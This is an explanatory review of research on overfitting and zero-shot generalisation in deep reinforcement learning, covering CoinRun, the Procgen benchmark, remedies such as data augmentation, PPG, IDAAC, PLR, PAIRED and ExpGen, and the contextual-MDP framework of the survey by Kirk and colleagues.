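# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2023, and the survey by Kirk and colleagues

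## How deep reinforcement learning agents were found to overfit, up to 2018

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as the current frame of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights over millions of steps. An episode is one playthrough, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

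By 2018, deep reinforcement learning agents played Go, chess and many Atari games very well, and researchers were starting to apply the same methods to healthcare, finance and power grids. These applications depend on generalisation, meaning a policy's ability to work in situations the agent did not meet in training. Several groups measured generalisation directly in 2018 and mostly found it to be poor.

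The measurement is simplest when an environment comes in levels. A level is one instance of the environment, for example one map of a game. In procedural generation an algorithm builds each level from a random seed, a number that settles every random choice the algorithm makes, so the same seed always gives the same map. A researcher can reserve some seeds for training and others for testing. In a zero-shot test the agent plays the test levels with its weights frozen and gets no further training on them. (Robert Kirk and colleagues later formalised this setting, in their 2021 survey, as a contextual Markov decision process.)

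The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a difference of two averages over seeds. With N training seeds, M test seeds, and G(s) for the return the policy collects when the episode starts from seed s:

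gap = (1/N) · Σ G(training seed i) − (1/M) · Σ G(test seed j)

Suppose an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in which the highest possible return is 10. It averages 9.5 on those levels and 6.0 on a thousand levels it has not seen, so the gap is 3.5. A large gap is the sign of overfitting, which means that the agent has learned details specific to its training levels. The gap does not measure skill, though. An agent that averages 1.0 on both sets has a gap of zero but plays badly, so one has to read the gap alongside the test score.

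The way the test levels are made also affects what a gap between training and test scores means. If the same generator makes both sets with the same settings, the test levels are new but statistically like the old ones, and a gap is evidence of memorising. If the researcher changes the settings for the test, for example by altering the physics or making the maps harder, the distribution shifts, and a policy can fail without having memorised anything. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau called the first case "within-task" and the second "out-of-task" generalisation. CoinRun, the best known of the 2018 benchmarks, mixes the two slightly.

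### Why the gap went unmeasured

Reinforcement learning researchers did not usually keep a separate test set, as is standard in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Their standard benchmarks were the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, and control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained an agent on a game or a simulated robot and then reported its score on that same game or robot. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) suspected that this was why the field so rarely used the standard remedies for overfitting, since identical training and test sets leave no gap between training and test performance for those remedies to reduce.

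Researchers did worry about one kind of memorising. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a game always started in the same state and the same actions nearly always had the same results, so a program could score highly by storing one good sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records everything it has tried and follows the best sequence found so far. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had made Atari famous as a testbed.

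Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, where at each step the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Other groups had varied the starting point instead, by opening each episode with a random number of idle moves or by starting the agent partway through a human's game. Machado and colleagues thought this too weak, because the game is still deterministic after the start and an algorithm like the Brute can still exploit that.

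So sticky actions do catch an algorithm that replays stored button presses, but the experiment does not establish that an agent which performs well despite them has learned to play. A neural network receives the screen as input at every step, so it might memorise in a way that sticky actions do not disrupt.

### The maze experiments

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for overfitting in a small grid maze containing five objects. Two were worth +1 each, two were worth −1 each, and the fifth gave 0.1 and ended the episode, so the best possible return was 2.1. An agent that had not finished after 200 steps lost a point. Some mazes were empty rooms, some had scattered blocks, and some had tunnel-like walls. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, while a separate process continually tested the current network on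 levels outside the training set.

Agents reached the optimal return in training in every case, but not on the test levels. In the empty room, the best agents trained on 10 levels averaged −0.1 on new ones. The average rose to 1.2 with 100 training levels, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000, differences that training scores alone would not have shown.

The researchers then removed anything general that an agent could learn about the objects. In each training level they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, and tied the flips to the level's seed, so that a bomb might be worth +1 in one level and −1 in another. The only way to score well was to remember each object's reward in each level. Agents trained on 1,000 of these levels in the empty room still averaged 2.0 in training, but −0.1 on test levels. At 10,000 levels the networks began to run out of capacity,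 though they still averaged 1.2 in training.

Random starts and sticky actions did little to prevent or detect this overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues used them during training, test scores rose slightly, but in the empty room the agents still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. They then tried to detect overfitting by adding the randomness only when they evaluated trained agents on the training levels, but badly overfitted agents kept their high scores.

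Recordings of individual episodes suggest why. A sticky action moves the agent a square or so off its route, to a spot it has probably visited in training, and the agent steers back. In one recording, an agent trained on only ten levels still solved one of them at a stickiness of 0.99, even though the game carried out almost none of its choices on time. Late actions can still work because an action chosen for the previous frame usually still moves the agent in the right direction.

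Random starts were a harsher check. When the same agent was placed at a new spot in a maze it had mastered, it bumped into walls until time ran out. But an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards passed this check too, because it had learned to navigate and had memorised only the value of each object. Zhang and colleagues concluded, it seems rightly, that researchers should keep separate test levels even when the environment is noisy.

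They also found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, generalised better on ordinary mazes than densely connected networks did (2.0 against 1.6 with 1,000 training levels in the empty room). An object's value in an ordinary maze does not depend on its location, and convolutional networks have that assumption built in.

Other groups ran tests of their own in the same year.

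- Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, split the levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games into training and test sets, and their agents played the training levels well but the test levels badly unless they could first practise on them.
- Farebrother and colleagues, in work that Cobbe and colleagues summarise, tested agents on alternative game modes of Atari games and found that two remedies from supervised learning, L2 regularisation and dropout, helped the agents learn features that carried over.
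- Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics parameters of six control tasks and found that two ordinary algorithms generalised better than variants designed for the purpose.
- Justesen and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used generated levels of simple video games, in which agents did poorly at difficulty settings missing from their training.
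- Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that in Thrower, a MuJoCo task in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, five training seeds were enough for good generalisation, while a version with five boxes still showed overfitting at 100 seeds.

These results do not settle how much training variety an agent needs. Five seeds were enough for Thrower, but the tunnel mazes took more than a thousand levels.

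### CoinRun

In December 2018 Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, published CoinRun, a simple platform game built to answer that question with a curve. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The coin's fixed position made no difference to these experiments, but alignment researchers later ran instructive experiments in which they moved it.

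A seed determines each level completely. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image centred on its character, with two small squares in the corner that indicate its speed. The designers wanted a game that existing algorithms could master given enough training levels, so that failure on new levels would reflect too little variety in training rather than the game being too hard. CoinRun later became the first environment of Procgen, a larger benchmark introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

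Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on a new level every episode, generated from one of about four billion possible seeds. Each agent trained for 256 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that plays a batch of episodes, shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

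According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, an agent replayed each training level "thousands to millions" of times, but the announcement's own figures imply fewer. The ninth agent played roughly two million episodes. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels would have played each about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

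The team ran the experiment with two convolutional networks, the three-layer Nature-CNN from DQN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The scores below are from the paper's appendix, and a score of 100 would mean reaching the coin in every episode.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
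| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent that had nearly mastered 100 levels of the game CoinRun reached the coin in fewer than a third of new levels. They described the overfitting as substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000, which was far more levels than earlier work on transfer had used.

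Subtracting the test column from the training column overstates overfitting, because in this version of the experiment the training levels covered all difficulties, while the test set contained only hard levels, which the team chose to get a sharper signal. The unbounded agent in the last row never repeats a level and so cannot overfit to any of them, yet with Nature-CNN it still scores almost 14 points lower on the test set because of the difference in difficulty. With IMPALA-CNN, that difference accounts for under three points. It is safer to compare each test score with the one at the bottom of its column. On that comparison, Nature-CNN is about 27 points short at 4,000 levels and 7 short at 16,000, so the finding still holds, but the effect is smaller.

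Two further environments gave similar results. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it and needs some memory, a sizeable gap between training and test scores remained even at 20,000 training levels. The size of the gap again depends on the test set. With 1,000 training levels, the training score is 92 in both the first and final versions of the paper, but the test score is 37 in the first version and 68 in the final one, where the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels.

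The second, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over larger levels. Adding training levels eventually raised the *training* score too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unbounded supply. In supervised learning, a bigger training set usually makes the training data harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the opposite result here to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a built-in curriculum. With more levels, an agent is more likely to learn skills that help across all of them.

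To test remedies, the team fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels, few enough that the baseline overfitted badly. The larger network raised the result on test levels from 36.6 to 54.8 (second row of the table). A still deeper and wider version of IMPALA-CNN did better again, but increasing the size further brought diminishing returns.

They then tried the standard techniques of supervised learning on the ordinary IMPALA-CNN. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, narrowed the gap noticeably. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed it less. Data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, gave a clear improvement. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using each batch's statistics.

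Adding randomness worked better than all four of these. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the policy for staying less certain of its choices, and the two methods worked about equally well. Some of their advantage may come from the length of the runs, which lasted 512 million steps. The baseline agent had begun to overfit at around 200 million, so stopping it early would have slightly improved its result.

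This result is compatible with the maze study, although randomness had failed to prevent overfitting there. Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent can still memorise under random starts and sticky actions, but they also saw test scores rise a little with both. Cobbe and colleagues showed that, in a game with regularities worth learning, noise can lead an agent to rely more on those regularities and less on memorisation. They expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments, and to be smaller where the game is already random.

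Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty did only slightly better on test levels than using the best of them alone. If each corrected a different fault, the gains should have roughly added up. The result suggests that all three act on much the same underlying cause, as Cobbe and colleagues tentatively concluded, though the evidence is three runs on a single set of 500 levels. They had little success when they also added the two kinds of randomness, and could not explain why.

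## Procgen and the search for remedies, 2019 to 2023

CoinRun is a single game, and a remedy that works in a platform game may do nothing in a maze. In December 2019 the same group at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 generated games including CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as matching the variety of the Atari collection with games that an agent cannot master by memorising. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes ranging from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. In Heist, the player collects keys scattered around a maze to open coloured locks and reach a gem. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Every game supplies a 64 × 64 colour image and accepts the same 15 actions, so researchers can run one algorithm on all of them unchanged.

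There are two standard protocols. On the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). On the easy setting it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours, and most of the researchers discussed below chose this one. In both cases the agent then plays levels from the game's full range of seeds. (Kirk and colleagues later criticised benchmarks that vary nothing but the seed.)

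Scores differ in scale from game to game, so the benchmark converts them before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average return, R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the screen blanked out. In the easy version of Maze, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5. A PPO agent that averages 5.6 on new mazes therefore has a normalised return of (5.6 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.12. It does only slightly better than an agent that cannot see the screen, even though its raw score is more than half the maximum.

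The OpenAI group trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also played the training levels badly.

Another experiment imitated Atari by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

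Larger networks fairly consistently scored higher on both training and test levels. The group doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

### The 2020 competition

A contest at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, used Procgen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Entrants submitted training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public games and on four new ones that entrants never saw. In the generalisation track, each agent could train on 200 levels for up to 8 million steps and two hours on one GPU, and then played 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

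The competition drew 545 registrants, and ten teams reached the final. The winner, TRI, combined image augmentation with the PPG algorithm and had a mean normalised return of 0.608, against 0.200 for the organisers' PPO baseline. The runner-up, MSRL, scored 0.529 using ordinary PPO with a larger network, an L2 penalty and a careful search for good training settings, and found no benefit from augmentation.

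So a well-tuned version of PPO, the standard algorithm, closed about four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and the winner. This calls for some caution about any method judged by its gain over PPO, since the size of that gain depends on how well PPO was tuned.

### Irrelevant detail in the image

One explanation of the gap is that agents rely on the wrong parts of the image. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earn reward by moving right. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target score on the training levels. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141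 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The gains were modest, perhaps because the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which stayed visible.

Song and colleagues wrote the observation in a level with seed θ as

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

where s is the true state of the game. The function f gives the features that mean the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters, g_θ gives features that depend on the level's seed, such as the background, and h merges them into one image. Observational overfitting is reliance on g_θ. A policy that ignores g_θ entirely has no gap of this kind, because changing θ does not change its behaviour. In a simple linear control problem, the gap grew as the researchers added irrelevant inputs. It shrank when they added layers to the policy, even though the extra layers could not represent anything new. This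 may be part of the reason why larger networks do better on Procgen.

One remedy is to alter the images in ways that should not matter and train the agent to ignore the changes. The CoinRun team had already tried this by adding coloured rectangles to the images. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the usual way of applying such alterations does not work properly with PPO. Each PPO update uses the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to the old policy's. If the new policy receives an altered image and the old one received the original, this ratio no longer measures how much the policy has changed. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, agents trained with some alterations applied in this way scored well below agents trained with plain PPO.

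Their method, DrAC, keeps the original images in PPO's own objective and uses the altered ones only in two penalties. It relies on the fact that PPO learns a value estimate alongside the policy, which is a prediction of the return still to come. The agent maximises

J_PPO − α · (G_π + G_V)

where G_π measures how much the action probabilities shift when the image is altered, G_V is the squared change in the value estimate, and α sets the weight of the penalties.

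The best alteration differs between games, and not in ways that are easy to guess. UCB-DrAC therefore chooses among eight, including cropping, rotation and colour changes, while the agent trains. Before each update it picks the alteration f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c · √( log t / N(f) )

Q(f) is the average return after recent updates that used f, N(f) is the number of times the method has tried f, t is the number of updates so far, and c is a constant. The second term is large for alterations that the method has rarely tried, so it doesn't abandon any of them too early. The method settled on colour changes in Ninja, a platform game, and on cropping in Dodgeball.

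On test levels, UCB-DrAC's average score across the 16 games was 40% higher than PPO's, while picking alterations at random gained only 3%. UCB-DrAC's median gain was 18.5%, so large gains in a few games account for much of the average.

### Separating the policy from the value estimate

PPO agents usually compute the policy and the value estimate with one shared network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that sharing a network encourages memorising, and illustrated this with two levels of Ninja. Both levels start with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

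The only reward is 10 at the end, and the value estimate discounts it for every step of delay. At a typical discount of 0.999 per step, the correct values at the start of the two levels are about 9.8 and 9.5. Only incidental details in the opening picture, such as the background, reveal the length of the level, so a network can predict the value accurately only by memorising which background goes with which length. If the policy uses the same internal features, it also comes to depend on background colour, which is useless in new levels.

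The researchers trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate value estimates generalised better. This result fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, since more levels would both improve generalisation and make values harder to memorise.

Two completely separate networks are not a solution, because the policy's own training signal is too noisy to learn good visual features from. PPG, which Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, alternates between two phases:

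1. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network.
2. In the auxiliary phase, which comes after a number of policy updates, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra output. A penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were.

The policy network thus gains useful features from value prediction without the two objectives competing at every update. PPG was designed to speed up learning and was not presented as a remedy for overfitting, but Raileanu and Fergus measured its test scores at 52% above PPO's.

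Their own method, IDAAC, trains the policy network to predict the *advantage* instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour from the same position, and it depends much less than the value does on how many steps remain. IDAAC also trains a second network to predict, from the policy network's features, which of two moments in an episode came first, and trains the policy network to make that prediction impossible.

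IDAAC's test scores were 64% above PPO's. Without the guessing game they were 62% above, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from moving value prediction to a separate network and having the policy network predict advantage instead. A version with separate networks in which the policy network still predicted value did worse on test levels, which is better evidence for the memorising account than the correlation is.

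### Choosing which levels to train on

Standard training picks levels uniformly at random, though an agent learns little from a level that it always solves or one that it has no hope of solving. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed a method, PLR, that favours levels in between. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, PLR either draws an unseen training level or replays an old one. Replay becomes more likely as the unseen levels run out.
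2. After the episode, it gives the level a score, the average size of the error in the agent's value estimates. Errors tend to be large where the agent succeeds only some of the time.
3. It ranks the levels it has seen by score and gives each a weight based on 1/rank. In the simplest case, three levels would have replay probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%.
4. It mixes in a preference for levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

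PLR improved test scores significantly in 10 of the 16 games. Raileanu and Fergus reported an average gain over PPO of 28%, and Jiang and colleagues reported a gain of 76% when they combined PLR with UCB-DrAC. It makes sense that the two methods work well together, because UCB-DrAC's augmentation changes what the agent learns from an image, while PLR changes which levels the images come from.

PLR can only select from existing levels, whereas PAIRED, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains a generator to build new ones. PAIRED rewards the generator for regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's return. Rewarding it only for making the agent fail could lead it to produce unsolvable mazes, but these have zero regret because no agent could get a higher return on them.

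The best achievable return is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return as a stand-in:

estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. If the antagonist scores 0.9 in a maze and the protagonist scores 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7. If both score 0.9 or both score 0, the estimate is zero and the generator gets no reward. As the protagonist masters simple mazes, the generator has to build harder ones. PAIRED agents did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random levels or against a generator rewarded only for making them fail. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. In a solvable maze that neither agent solves, the true regret is high but the estimate is zero.

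*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) brought the two methods together. PAIRED creates levels but adapts slowly, while PLR adapts quickly but creates nothing and, in its original form, carries no guarantee about the worst case. The paper extends PAIRED's theory to a modified PLR that does carry such a guarantee, provided that training reaches an equilibrium. (Alignment researchers later tested regret as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal.)

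### Uncertainty about the task

An agent can identify a level by more than its background. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, noted that an agent might recognise a CoinRun level because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. They proved that, on a finite set of levels, a policy that identifies the level and exploits what it remembers can outscore one that relies on general rules. Changing the colours does not remove such a clue, because the agent has to look at the enemies.

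Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argued that an agent can generalise badly even if it has not picked up any misleading clue. They turned a standard dataset of clothing pictures into a game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again at the same picture.

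In training, the best policy is always to name the right label on the first guess. The DQN algorithm learned to do that, and on new pictures it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Suppose that, based on the training pictures, a new picture has a 0.6 probability of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress, and that an episode allows 20 guesses.

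- Always guessing "shirt" costs 20 points in 40% of episodes, for an average of −8.
- Trying shirt, then coat, then dress costs 0, 1 or 2 points, for an average of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5.
- An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It averages about −1.7.

All three policies could score perfectly in training, where the agent knows every label, so training reward gives no reason to prefer the second or third.

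Ghosh and colleagues generalised this by noting that a limited set of training levels is compatible with many different rules for how the game works. At test time the agent is therefore uncertain which rules hold, even if the screen shows everything relevant, and its problem is equivalent to one in which part of the state is hidden. They called this an *epistemic POMDP*, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. They proved that the best policy for new levels generally needs memory, or randomness if it has no memory, and that a policy that is optimal in training can do arbitrarily worse on those levels. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable fix, because an agent should randomise only where it is uncertain.

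Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours, so it behaves more randomly where they differ. LEEP beat PPO on test levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested how much removing visual detail helps generalisation. They hid the walls and the cheese in Maze, which left almost no detail to overfit to, and gave the agent a memory. The agent solved 85% of its 128 training mazes by bumping into walls until it could tell which maze it was in, but on new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

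Their method, ExpGen, replaces LEEP's random actions with those of a policy that has memory and is trained only to explore. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and a similar earlier image from the same episode, so it earns more for reaching places that look new. This policy generalised well. With 200 training mazes its generalisation gap was 1.7%, against 38.8% for a policy trained to find the cheese. ExpGen then trains ten ordinary reward-seeking policies. At test time the agent takes an action if enough of the ten choose it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps, in the hope of reaching a position where enough of them choose the same action.

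Zisselman and colleagues tabulated scores on test levels for all these methods under the easy protocol. Five of the games show the pattern:

| Game (highest possible score) | PPO | PLR | UCB-DrAC | PPG | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish (40) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Maze (10) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
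| Heist (10) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper (10) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Dodgeball (19) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The two explanations seem to fit different games. In BigFish, where a good policy is much the same in every level, methods that discourage reliance on irrelevant detail do very well. BigFish alone accounts for nearly half of IDAAC's average advantage over PPO across the 16 games in the full table. In Maze and Heist, where the right route depends on the level, those methods barely help. ExpGen, however, raises the normalised return in Maze from 0.12 to 0.66. LEEP's advantage in Dodgeball did not reappear in these runs, and no method does well there.

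ExpGen also has drawbacks. It needs eleven trained networks, and Zisselman and colleagues warned that exploring at test time is dangerous where one wrong action can be disastrous.

ExpGen with IDAAC had the best overall results on Procgen when it appeared in 2023. A later experiment in *Syllabus* (2024) suggests that the gains from different remedies may not add up. Across ten Procgen games, adding PLR to PPG gave worse test scores than choosing levels at random. With three passes of value training per update instead of one, PLR matched random selection but did not beat it. The suggested reason is that PLR ranks levels by errors in the value estimate, so a poorly trained estimate produces a poor ranking.

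## The survey by Kirk and colleagues, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 researchers had dozens of remedies for poor generalisation, but they had tested them on different kinds of unseen level and called all of it "generalisation". In November 2021 Kirk, Zhang and colleagues argued in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the word refers to a class of problems, and that anyone proposing a remedy should specify which of them it addresses. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2023 as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

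The new title describes the scope more accurately. The survey excludes methods that need extra training or data from the test levels, such as most meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a few practice episodes on each new task. It also excludes an older sense of generalisation, coping with unfamiliar states inside a single environment. Both versions leave out games with several learning agents and purely theoretical work.

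### Contexts

The survey's formalism is the contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Hallak and colleagues proposed in 2015. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A CMDP splits each state s into two parts:

s = (c, s′)

The context c stays fixed for a whole episode, while s′ covers everything that can change during it. The probability of a starting state is therefore

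p(s) = p(c) · p(s′ | c)

In Procgen, each game is a separate CMDP and the context is the seed. In Maze, the seed determines the walls and the cheese's location, while s′ includes the mouse's position. The context can affect the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the appearance of the screen, but not the set of available actions. The agent usually does not observe the context directly.

To define a test, a researcher picks a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. The agent trains on the CMDP restricted to C_train, and the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

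J(π) = R(π, M|C_test)

Here R(π, M|C_test) is the expected return of policy π on the CMDP M restricted to the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues call this problem zero-shot policy transfer. The generalisation gap is R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test). In Procgen's easy protocol, C_train is a set of 200 seeds and C_test is the full range of seeds.

The definition allows a policy to have memory and to adapt within an episode, so ExpGen's exploration of new mazes qualifies.

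The same notation fits problems outside games. In medicine, each patient could be a context, and treating new patients would be zero-shot transfer. In robotics, some contexts are simulations and others are real. But the definition doesn't require the test contexts to resemble the training ones. A game could have green doors that are safe in every training level and deadly in every test level, and no agent could learn from training to avoid them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any particular problem needs further assumptions before generalisation is feasible.

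### Familiar values, new combinations and extrapolation

Some unseen levels are much further from the training set than others. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The two never fall below 1 together. A researcher could then run three kinds of test:

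- **Interpolation:** friction 0.5 and gravity 1, which lies within the training set.
- **Combinatorial interpolation:** friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5. The agent has met each value but never the two together.
- **Extrapolation:** friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5, or friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5, where at least one value lies outside the training range.

The survey also defines combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the region covered by straight lines between training points (their convex hull). This definition does not fit the example, because those lines reach only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, while setting both to 0.5 gives a total of 1. It is clearer to define the category as new combinations of familiar values.

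The new combinations would be easier for the agent to handle if both settings varied together during training. Kirk and colleagues saw no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate at all, because the agent learns nothing in training about how to handle the new values. They thought extrapolation would require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about what changes, or adaptation during the episode.

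### What the benchmarks vary

The survey also catalogues the available environments by what changes from one context to the next. State variation means a different starting arrangement, such as a new maze layout. Observation variation changes what the agent sees, dynamics variation changes the effects of its actions, and reward variation changes what earns reward. Many environments fall into several rows of this table:

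| What varies | 2021 version (47 environments) | 2023 version (55 environments) |
|---|---|---|
| State | 35 | 42 |
| Observation | 26 | 29 |
| Reward | 15 | 20 |
| Dynamics | 17 | 19 |
| Dynamics alone | 1 | 1 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance arises partly because rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than writing a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward adds another difficulty because the agent needs some indication of the current goal. If one level rewards collecting apples and an identical-looking level rewards avoiding them, no single policy can do well in both.

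Kirk and colleagues sort methods for improving generalisation into three classes. The first makes training more like testing, as data augmentation, PLR and PAIRED do. The second tries to handle the differences that remain, either by making the policy ignore features that change between levels or by letting it adapt during an episode. The third tackles difficulties specific to reinforcement learning, or improves training without increasing overfitting, as PPG does.

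The boundaries between the classes are loose. The survey puts IDAAC among the methods that handle differences between training and test environments, but it puts the same method without its adversarial loss among those that improve training.

### How well the arguments hold up

The survey's best-known criticism is that benchmarks in which a seed controls everything are poorly suited to studying specific types of generalisation. A researcher using one can choose how many levels the agent trains on and little else. If an agent fails on new levels of Ninja, the researcher cannot tell from the score whether the new backgrounds or the new layouts were the cause, and cannot separate the two by picking different seeds, because that changes both.

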